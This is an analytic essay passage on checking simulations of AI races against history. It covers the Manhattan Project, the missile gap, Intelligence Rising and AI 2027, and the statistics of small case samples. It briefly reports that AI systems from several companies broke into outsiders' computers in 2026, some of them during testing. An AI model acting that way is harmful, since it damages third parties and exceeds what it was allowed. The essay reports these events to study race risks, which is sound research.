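By late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but work at Los Alamos continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. If a model's simulated developers slow down as soon as they learn that their rival isn't racing, the model also leaves out whatever kept the real project going, such as the war with Japan and the money and effort already spent.

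The second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles able to reach the United States. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear strategist at RAND, who wrote that a 1961 intelligence estimate found "exactly four" such Soviet missiles, compared with about forty American ones. The declassified estimate from September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. That would still leave the United States ahead, but by a ratio of between 1.6 and 4 to one, not ten to one.

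The Soviet Union was also competing, though it had deployed far fewer missiles than the Americans imagined. It had tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did, and it was developing a better one, the R-16. In October 1960, an R-16 exploded on its launch pad while technicians were working on the fuelled rocket. The explosion killed dozens of people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who had been pressing for a launch before the anniversary of the revolution.

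This accident gives only limited support to the claim that competitors who fall behind take more risks. The Soviet Union trailed in deployed missiles and ignored basic precautions, but the anniversary also created a deadline, and a single accident doesn't show how careful the same officials would have been if they had been ahead.

The American bomb project suggests that where competitors believe they stand in a race may matter more than where they actually stand. In 1942, when the project's scientists feared that Germany was ahead, they built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago, because a labour dispute had delayed the building meant for it outside the city. They trusted Enrico Fermi's calculations that they could control it, which proved correct. The United States was in fact ahead by then, so a researcher who coded actual position would record a leader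 taking a risk, while coding the scientists' beliefs could turn the same event into evidence about a laggard.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can show how much such a mistake might increase the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 1 and all capabilities known, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is two units ahead therefore takes full precautions. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster, even though it would have won with full precautions. To represent such mistakes, a simulation needs to store each player's actual position separately from its rival's estimate of it, and to let intelligence reports change the estimate.

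During the Cold War, analysts grew concerned that the action-reaction model of arms races had contributed to deeply flawed American policy. War on the Rocks, an American defence policy publication, describes three studies prompted by this concern, including a classified RAND study from the late 1960s by Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe.

Belfield and Ruhl looked for races that governments had mistakenly imagined, so their cases can't show how often governments make this mistake. Governments also underestimate their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence had expected. A simulation in which players always overestimate their rivals would therefore be as poorly supported as one in which they always judge them correctly.

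### Fitting a simulation to one industry

Most race models are too general to reproduce any particular history. In 1999, the economists Franco Malerba, Richard Nelson, Luigi Orsenigo and Sidney Winter proposed "history-friendly" models, which are built to represent a single industry. Their first model represented the computer industry.

The modelers began with the explanations that historians and industry experts had already given. IBM came to dominate mainframe computers and kept its position when microprocessors arrived. Microprocessors also made personal computers possible, and new companies opened that market. IBM entered it successfully but never dominated it as it had dominated mainframes.

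The economists then turned these explanations into rules. Simulated companies design computers that vary in performance and price, and they spend money on research. Mainframe customers care more about performance, while buyers of personal computers care more about price. Customers also tend to choose brands that are already popular. When microprocessors become available, new companies start using them, and established ones have to decide whether to switch.

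Next, the modellers looked for settings that reproduced the main historical pattern, though not exact sales figures. One dominant mainframe company had to survive the new technology, and the market for personal computers had to be less concentrated. Finally, they changed the factors that were supposed to explain this pattern. If brand loyalty protected IBM, weakening it should make a lasting monopoly less likely. This step separates history-friendly modelling from adjusting a model until it fits, because an explanation can fail this test even when the original settings reproduce history.

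However, such a failure shows only that the explanation doesn't work in the model. Nobody knows what would have happened to the real IBM if customers had been less loyal. The modellers also knew how history turned out before they wrote the rules, and other rules might have produced the same pattern. Malerba and Orsenigo built a separate model for the drug industry, so the computer-industry model's success did not test whether its rules apply elsewhere.

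Researchers could test a history-friendly model of a technology race on years they didn't use to calibrate it. For disk drives, they could choose the settings using data from 1971 to 1980, keep them fixed, and predict which companies would improve their drives between 1981 and 1988. They might compare these predictions with a baseline in which every company continues at its earlier pace. A simulation of AI developers could then use the same rule for how followers respond to a leader, with new values for costs and customers. If the rule had failed to predict how disk drive companies behaved in the later period, there would be little reason to trust it for AI.

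### Choosing analogues before seeing the results

A modeller can find support for almost any simulation by choosing among the many past races. Suppose 12 historical races are suitable and a claim holds in six of them. Four races drawn at random would all support the claim only 3% of the time, but a modeller who already knows the results can always pick four that do.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 in response to a rival Airbus model that was already selling well, and two crashes later killed 346 people. The case fits the claim about falling behind, but people remember it because of the crashes. A fair test would also include aircraft that manufacturers developed in response to a rival and that flew safely, and aircraft from manufacturers that were ahead.

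A researcher can reduce this problem by settling the following steps in advance and publishing them:

1. State the claim and the mechanism behind it. For the test claim, the mechanism is that a competitor learns it is behind and then reduces its precautions to catch up.
2. List the features that an analogue must have for this mechanism to operate. Competitors must have some idea of their position, be able to trade care for speed, and still have a chance of catching up.
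3. Define the cases by a rule that doesn't mention the outcome, such as every new airliner launched since 1960 by a company whose rival had already announced a competing model.
4. Ask people who don't know the outcomes to score each case on the required features, using only information from before the safety decision. Set the minimum score before they begin.
5. Write down what the simulation predicts for each case that qualifies, including cases where it predicts no effect.
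6. Only then collect the outcomes, and report all of them, along with the number of cases dropped because the records were missing.

People who know a famous case often know its outcome, so the fourth step works best if someone else prepares short, anonymous descriptions. Scoring each case twice also helps, because features such as "still had a chance of catching up" require some judgement.

The competitions discussed here show how demanding even the second step is:

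| Competition | Did competitors know their position? | Did researchers measure care or safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | No, until a rival's structure came out | Yes |
| Drug discovery | Partly | No, only investment |
| Disk drives | Largely, from products on sale | No, only technical progress |
| Atomic bomb | No, the United States misjudged it | Only in accounts of single decisions |
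| Missile gap | No, the United States misjudged it | Only in accounts of single accidents |

No case in the table meets the test claim's requirements in both columns. The protein races are a good analogue for testing whether the threat of competition makes people rush, and disk drives are a good analogue for testing whether followers innovate more than leaders. Using either as evidence that trailing AI developers will neglect safety requires an assumption that the data don't test. If no case reaches the minimum score, the researcher should report that there is no adequate analogue, without changing the threshold.

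## Checking earlier simulated AI races against what companies and states then did

Some simulations of AI races can now be compared with the AI industry, because the early years they cover have passed. Two examples are Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about states and companies, and AI 2027, a written scenario from April 2025 that its authors have graded against events. Neither race has reached its end in the real world, so only the early part of each can be compared.

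### How Intelligence Rising works

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", which shows how advances depend on one another. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other AI that learns by trial and error. The tree's fourth and highest level leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

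The teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some of their own moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice and partly by comparing the teams' military, diplomatic and cyber strength. When a team deploys transformative AI, a final dice roll usually determines whether the AI is safe.

The evidence comes from three facilitators who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. Each listed the patterns they remembered, aided by forms they had filled in after 17 of the 43 games. They then sorted their answers into twelve recurring storylines, in a session led by a fourth author who had run none of the games. The facilitators acknowledge that they had swapped lessons for years, so their memories are not independent. They also describe most storylines with words like "often" and "generally" instead of numerical probabilities,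 so a Brier score can't be calculated for them.

The players weren't typical either. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

### What the record can already contradict

Nothing that had happened by late 2026 could contradict two of the twelve storylines, because they take place entirely in the endgame. In one, several teams reach transformative AI on the same turn. In the other, the losing side attacks to stop the winner from deploying it. The same is true of parts of other storylines, such as companies leaving safety research until the last moment and governments breaking a treaty on transformative AI.

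Most of the rest can be checked, but some would be hard to get wrong. Players tried to accumulate researchers, data and computing power, as companies in any growing AI industry would. The storyline about American elections is a little more informative, because the games ended before the 2024 election. In the games, trust and agreements on AI usually suffered when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. This fits what Donald Trump did in January 2025, when he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. But new presidents often reverse their predecessors' orders, so a baseline that ignored AI would have predicted much the same.

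The designers made AI advance faster in the game than in their own median forecasts, both to make players consider that progress might be quicker than expected and because a short timeline kept the geopolitics familiar. By 2024 they had found, to their chagrin, that the game's pace was more accurate than their forecasts. Since they chose that pace for teaching, its accuracy is not evidence that they understood what drives AI progress. They also give only an overall judgement, without comparing each level of the tree with a date.

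The paper reports that the game clearly missed the importance of start-ups. The company roles went to tech giants, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. Microsoft was included mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By September 2026, the commentator Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the frontier as dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which began as start-ups. The designers had tried adding other teams early on and found that those without advanced research or the power to regulate it hardly affected the outcome. But that trial couldn't show that a newcomer might take the lead, because only teams the designers had chosen in advance could do so.

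In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories, mainly to gain computing power. No such invasion has happened, but this is weak evidence against the game. If the true chance were one in three, spread evenly over ten years, there would still be a 90% chance of no invasion in the first two and a half years. American export controls have instead been the main restriction on chips. The facilitators also concluded that supply disruptions slow AI without stopping it. China's progress under the controls is compatible with this, though nobody knows how far it would have got without them.

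Theft of models and research secrets was among the most common events in the games. The public record gives better evidence of weak security than of theft. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against criminal groups and insiders. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has since fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and restricted access to its most sensitive models. A successful theft by a foreign government might leave no public trace, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened.

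In 2026, companies' own AI systems broke into outsiders' computers. None of the twelve storylines includes this kind of incident, though teams in the games do hack each other on purpose. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and September, several of which arose during testing.

In the games, Chinese companies acted almost as one with their government, while American companies usually sided with theirs but bargained with it and sometimes deceived it. Events in September 2026 fit this pattern only partly, because the leading American companies opposed their government over the speed of AI development. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours, according to The New Indian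 Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, and within 72 hours Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax".

Amodei and Washington were closer on China, however. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China and to ensure that a slowdown did not let China overtake the United States. Anyone scoring the prediction that companies align with their states would have to specify beforehand whether it was about speed or rivalry with China.

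### No team held back transformative AI

No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about the risks, and those in company roles had often spent earlier turns persuading governments to take AI safety seriously.

If all 43 games had reached this decision independently, the chance of seeing no delays would be less than 5% for any true delay rate of 7% or more. But the games shared their rules and facilitators, and the rules discouraged waiting. The decision came at the end of the game, so a team that waited had no later turn in which to benefit and might see a rival win. Players also cause no real harm if the dice go wrong, and they may want to see how the story ends. The designers could test how much the rules contributed by hiding which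 turn is the last, or by awarding as many points for a safe deployment two turns later.

The result also covers only what players did once they had transformative AI. None of them stopped at that point, but the same facilitators report that some players paused development earlier, and that this frequently improved the outcome.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few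 months apart. Anthropic also put off the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect misuse, but continued smaller-scale research.

None of this refutes the finding from the games. Anthropic postponed training a new model, which resembles the earlier pauses that some players chose. The pause in releases does concern finished models, but it limits who may use them, and its stated purpose is to prevent misuse by customers. In the games, players had to decide whether to deploy a transformative system that might itself be unsafe.

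The announcement doesn't confirm the finding either, because Anthropic hasn't faced that choice. A company that delays training by six weeks might also hold back a transformative system, or it might deploy one if it believed a rival was days away from deploying its own.

Outsiders can't check the length of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

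Two other decisions in 2026 came closer to the situation in the games, because both companies had a working model and strong competitors. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. These cases count against the broader idea that competing companies never hold back a finished model, though neither model was transformative in the game's sense.

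### Whether rivals' moves change safety practice

Neither the games nor the real delays show whether companies take fewer precautions because of their rivals. The most direct evidence would be a change in a company's safety practices that can be traced to a competitor's actions.

Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety tests and now allowed days. Shorter testing fits a race, but a company that releases smaller updates more often may also need less testing for each one. OpenAI was also one of the leaders at the time, so the case isn't clear evidence about companies that have fallen behind.

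Companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out which precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, sometimes mention rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition could affect its safeguards, but not that it has ever relaxed one for that reason.

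Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is stronger evidence because a decision-maker named rivals as a reason for it. The company dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. However, a public explanation may leave out other reasons.

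Without such a statement, a revision is much weaker evidence that a company retreated under pressure. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these frameworks to early versions of a product, which companies should release quickly and keep improving. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise them. A researcher who counted every revision as a retreat would include changes that the companies had planned from the start.

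Delays are just as ambiguous. In 2024, Amodei stopped giving a date for Claude Opus 3.5, which Anthropic had planned to release that year. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* gives no safety reason for the delay and describes similar delays across the industry, where companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest models. If a rival had had a safety scandal that month, observers could easily have mistaken the delay for caution.

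Rivals can also push each other towards more safety. In his November essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. He claims those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think will get them hired.

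In a more public example from September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that his company would do so too. OpenAI might have acted without Amodei's essay, although the order of events suggests that one company influenced the other. Both companies were responding to the same summer of AI hacking incidents, and according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. The article also reports Elon Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A record of who "slowed down" would therefore need separate entries for research and releases.

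The new evaluators could collect much better data. For every model, they could record how much testing the company planned and how much it did. If a rival unexpectedly released a strong model between the planning and the testing, they could compare the difference between planned and actual testing with the difference for the company's other models, when no rival had done so. They could also ask managers beforehand whether they thought they were ahead or behind, because most evidence on the test claim lacks this information. Anthropic held back Mythos while it believed it had a lead of several months. This fits the idea that being ahead lets a company be cautious, but nobody knows what Anthropic would have done with the same model if it had been behind.

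Anthropic's training delay could also help check a two-player model described in The New Indian Express, in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard rushes to catch up. If trailing developers shortened their planned tests while Anthropic waited, that would support both this pattern and the claim about testing.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races against a Chinese company called DeepCent. AI takes over coding and then AI research, which leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said his group had found no good scenarios that followed the story to its end. The group based its scenario partly on wargames, according to the introduction to *AI 2027*. Events in it move faster than some members expected.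 Lifland's median date for an AI that could outperform the best human coders was 2030, so a delay of a year or two would not refute his forecast.

The first grading, by Lifland and Kokotajlo in February 2026, gave results that varied widely by measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, they had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted for the leading company.

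The overall pace relative to the scenario depends on how these results are averaged. Averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, largely because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower range because they considered computing power less central than capabilities. An error in a graph they had published also affected the comparison. The length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace in the model the graph was supposed to illustrate.

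By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Part of the rise from their earlier estimate may have come from removing older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been disappointing. In November, METR estimated faster progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if that estimate was right, one measure, the acceleration due to AI, was five months ahead of the scenario.

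Interim judgements of these scenarios have held up poorly. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a persistent critic, announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. Any verdict on a scenario's dates is provisional until those dates have passed.

For the study of races, the predictions about competitors matter more than the pace of progress, and the authors did less well on these:

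| Prediction in AI 2027 | Authors' assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | Roughly right; one index gave four months |
| China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | This had probably not happened |
| By then, the leader is secure against criminal groups and insiders | Anthropic and OpenAI were not |

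The first error could be the most important for safety. A company six months ahead could pause for six weeks four times and still be in front, while a company one month ahead would lose its lead after one such pause. A scenario can therefore be nearly right about the pace of technology and still be wrong about how much time the leader has to be careful.

Accurate capability predictions are also weak evidence that a simulation got the race right unless they beat a simple baseline. A survey of forecasters is a useful baseline because the respondents only had to predict numbers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecasts were mostly close, apart from a cybersecurity test on which they were 20 points too low. They predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They were worse than AI 2027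 on revenue, underestimating the companies' combined total by about half. The forecasters therefore did well on benchmarks without a scenario like AI 2027's race between OpenBrain and DeepCent.

The forecasters' results are easy to confuse with tests of their scenario, so it helps to separate them:

| Result | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|
| Grades of February and August 2026 | A test of the scenario, marked by its own authors |
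| METR's November estimate for Anthropic | A new measurement, based partly on judgement |
| Acceleration "five months ahead" | A test of one part of the scenario, which depends on METR's estimate and a model to interpret it |
| New dates for automated coding | A model output |
| Effect of Anthropic's delay | A model output |

The last row refers to Lifland's December estimate that the six-week delay would gain only two or three days, about 6% of the delay. Researchers can't test this figure directly because they can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had started training in November. They can only check its inputs, such as how much research continued during the delay. According to Business Today, Anthropic was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, which could slow its other work more than a late start would.

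The delay also makes future grading harder. Since August, the group has assumed in its forecasts that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which is a sensible way to separate technology from politics. But if a milestone arrives late after a slowdown, scoring the forecast will require estimating how long the slowdown delayed it, and that estimate would also come from a model.

### When players and officials have read the simulation

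A forecast about an AI race can reach the people running the race and affect what they do. According to Marcus, Vice President JD Vance mentioned AI 2027 publicly, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when one of its authors moved the date back. The AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Four groups from AI companies have played Intelligence Rising, which its designers created partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks.

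A published forecast can become wrong because people act on it. Suppose a simulation gives a probability *q* that the leading company will deploy a dangerous system without waiting, and the company's managers read the forecast. A higher *q* makes them more careful, so suppose the actual probability is 0.9 − 0.5*q*. Without a published forecast, it would be 90%. A modeller who correctly calculates that 90% and publishes it lowers the probability to 45%. The forecast's expected Brier score (lower is better) is then 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, even though the model was right about the world before publication. The only forecast that stays correct after the managers read it is 60%, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

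Other forecasts become more likely to come true because they are published. A government that reads that its rival is about to start a crash programme may start one first. If the probability of a crash programme is 0.2 + 0.6*q*, where *q* is the published forecast, publishing 80% makes the probability 68%, while publishing 20% makes it 32%. Each forecast then seems better founded than it was, because publishing it moved the probability towards it.

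People disagree about which effect AI 2027 has had. Marcus called such material practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because it helps them raise money for the race it warns about. The AI 2027 authors want the opposite effect. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a temporary pause, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. If governments followed that plan, AI 2027 would look like a failed prediction because it had worked as a warning.

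Dates can exclude some explanations. The forecasters' prediction of 10 November can't have caused Anthropic's training delay, because the company had already disclosed a delay in October. METR's findings might have contributed to the delay, since Anthropic had invited METR to examine its data, but Anthropic could also have drawn its own conclusions from the same data. The forecasters used the phrase "pacing the frontier" in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* in early August, about five weeks before Amodei's first essay. But they took it from an open letter that Amodei could also have read, so the shared wording doesn't show that they influenced him.

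Another problem is that simulations influence one another. Wargames helped to shape AI 2027, people who have read it now take part in new games, and language models trained since April 2025 were probably trained on it. If all of them produce a race that ends in disaster, they may agree because they draw on the same ideas. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players in later years arrived knowing more about AI risk.

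Forecasters could give some predictions to a third party to keep sealed until the outcome is known, so that these predictions can't affect it. But a sealed warning about a catastrophe couldn't help anyone prevent it. In games, researchers can measure a published forecast's influence directly by randomly choosing half of the groups to read AI 2027 before they play. If 20% of those groups and 2% of the others delayed deploying transformative AI, reliably detecting the difference would take about 44 games with each kind of group. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising needed nearly four years to run 43 games.

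## How much a few historical cases can show

Researchers testing a simulation against past races usually have only a handful of suitable cases. As an invented example, suppose a simulation gives a 30% chance of catastrophe per race, a rival model gives 5%, and none of eight past races ended in catastrophe. The same arithmetic applies to any short record without a catastrophe.

### Eight races without a catastrophe

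If each race has a 30% chance of catastrophe and the races are independent, the probability that all eight avoid it is 0.7⁸, or about 0.058. If the chance is 5%, as in the rival model, the probability is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The evidence is therefore about 11.5 times more probable under the rival model, a ratio known as the Bayes factor.

To work out how likely the rival is to be right, a researcher has to multiply the Bayes factor of 11.5 by the odds they would have given the rival before seeing the record, so it isn't necessarily 11.5 times as likely to be right. Someone who thought the two models equally plausible should now be 92% confident in the rival. Someone who had good reasons to favour the 30% model by ten to one should be only 54% confident in the rival.

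Another common calculation seems to contradict the Bayes factor. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an upper bound for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. The 95% bound is the rate at which *n* independent cases would all escape harm only 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight races, this upper bound is about 31%, so the record doesn't exclude the 30% model at the usual standard. That is compatible with the Bayes factor, because a record with no catastrophes has a 5.8% chance under the 30% model, just above the cut-off, but is much more likely under the rival model. A ninth race without a catastrophe would lower the bound to 28% and exclude the 30% model, even though the Bayes factor would rise only from 11.5 to 15.6.

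The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show this with the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of the rate, based on everything they knew about the test, gave 5.3%. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, anyone who used 31% to calculate how many catastrophes a treaty would prevent would probably exaggerate the treaty's benefit.

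A best estimate needs a starting assumption, which matters a great deal when the data contain no catastrophes. If every catastrophe rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate after eight races without a catastrophe is 10%. Another standard "neutral" assumption gives 5.6%. Winkler and colleagues point out that both assumptions imply a 50% chance that the rate is above 50%, which is rarely believable, and recommend using what is already known about the event.

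Eight races provide even less evidence about low rates of catastrophe. Eight races without a catastrophe favour a 1% chance per race over a 5% chance by a factor of only 1.4. It would take 56 such races to reach a factor of ten.

### Why eight cases may count as fewer

With only four independent races, the evidence is much weaker:

| | Eight races | Four races |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no catastrophe at 30% | 0.058 | 0.24 |
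| Probability of no catastrophe at 5% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Bayes factor for the 5% model | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% upper bound on the rate | 31% | 53% |

Eight cases can easily contain only about four cases' worth of information, especially if several come from the Cold War. Kennedy and Khrushchev led their countries through both the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with many of the same advisers and weapons. If both crises ended without war because these two men feared nuclear war, the second adds little evidence to the first. The missile gap, which a researcher might list as a third case, was part of the same rivalry in the same few years.

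Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, work out the effect of such overlap for American elections. Forecasters predict results in all 50 states, but an error in one state tends to recur in others. Their formula implies that *N* cases from one period, with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, estimate an average rate about as well as this number of independent cases:

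*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.14 between cases, eight cases would provide about as much evidence as four independent ones. At that correlation, adding more crises from the same period could never raise the total above the equivalent of about seven independent cases.

The loss can be much greater if one shared condition determines the risk for the whole period. Suppose the first model's 30% risk is an average over two equally likely kinds of period: one where every race carries a 60% risk, and one where no race carries any. If all eight races come from the same period, the probability of a clean record is about 0.50, because the period may have been a safe one. The Bayes factor for the rival then falls from 11.5 to 1.3.

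Larger datasets have the same problem. *Simple tests for arms races war* (Steven Miller, 2025) examines 2,324 confrontations between rival states. War followed 20 of the 95 confrontations that came after a mutual military build-up (21%) and 180 of the other 2,229 (8%). This difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the confrontations were independent. But the first ten in the data involve only two pairs of states, with seven between the United States and Cuba and three between the United States and Mexico, so the evidence is probably weaker than the number of confrontations suggests.

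### Two explanations for the same record

Different mechanisms can produce the same outcome, which researchers call equifinality. The eight races might have avoided catastrophe because competitors were careful and dangerous incidents were rare, or because incidents were common but back-up systems and alert staff almost always contained them. The table gives two invented versions of the 5% model, one for each explanation, and a version of the 30% model. A near miss is a serious incident that could have become a catastrophe but didn't.

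| Model | No serious incident | Near miss | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, careful competitors | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 5%, good containment | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Eight races without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.66 under both 5% models, so this outcome can't distinguish between them. The difference matters for policy because cutting back-up systems would do little harm under the first explanation and a great deal under the second.

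Evidence about how the races were run could distinguish the two models. If competitors were careful, the archives should show managers postponing tests after warnings, and few emergencies. If containment prevented disasters, the archives should show managers overruling warnings, followed by alarms, shutdowns and last-minute repairs. Suppose historians find a near miss in four of the eight races and no serious incident in the others. This record would be 625 times more probable under the containment model than under the model with careful competitors.

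The claim that competitors who fall behind take more risks needs similar evidence. A trailing company that shortens its safety tests may be trying to catch up, or it may have run out of money and need to sell something soon. Minutes of the meeting where managers cut the tests might record the reason. A researcher could also check whether leading companies with equally little cash shortened their tests.

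### How to get a good fit too easily

A simulation can match a few cases because its designer adjusted it until it did. Suppose four of eight past races ended in a serious accident, and a modeller looks for a feature that separates them from the other four, such as a deadline, secrecy or a change of leader. A feature that is present or absent at random, with equal probability, has a 1 in 128 chance of appearing in every race in one group and none in the other. A modeller who examines 100 irrelevant features of this kind has a 54% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. Statisticians call this overfitting. The chosen feature would probably fail on new races, but there may be none to test it on.

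A Bayes factor can penalise this kind of flexibility, provided that the researcher doesn't just use the best-fitting setting. For example, a model might have one adjustable number, the chance of catastrophe in each race, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. After eight clean races, the modeller can set it to zero and fit the record perfectly. But the probability of this record is only one in nine when averaged over all the settings the model allowed beforehand. The fixed 5% model gives the record a probability about six times as high.

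Choosing cases after their outcomes are known is as misleading here as it is with analogues for technology races. If the true chance of catastrophe is 30% per race, there is a 5.8% chance that eight races chosen in advance will all avoid it. But a modeller who starts with twelve races and can find reasons to drop any four will be able to present eight without a catastrophe 72% of the time.

The starting date of a record can affect the conclusion, as in the debate about whether the world has been in a "long peace" since 1945. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6 years before 1940 and about every 13 years afterwards. But when he simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful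 as the post-war one. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before it could be distinguished from chance.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) estimate that wars with more than five million casualties have been 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur randomly at a constant average rate, about half of all sixty-year periods would contain none.

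*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that the long peace may be a case of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. Counting from the end of the deadliest war on record makes almost any later period look peaceful. The review also quotes an earlier example from the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought wars were clearly becoming less frequent because his country had been at peace for nearly forty years until a recent war.

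However, some tests do find a change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel compared the size of large wars before and after 1945 or 1950 and could reject the hypothesis of no change, but only for some definitions of a large war. Clauset's results also allow for a moderate change, though they rule out a dramatic one.

### Catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them

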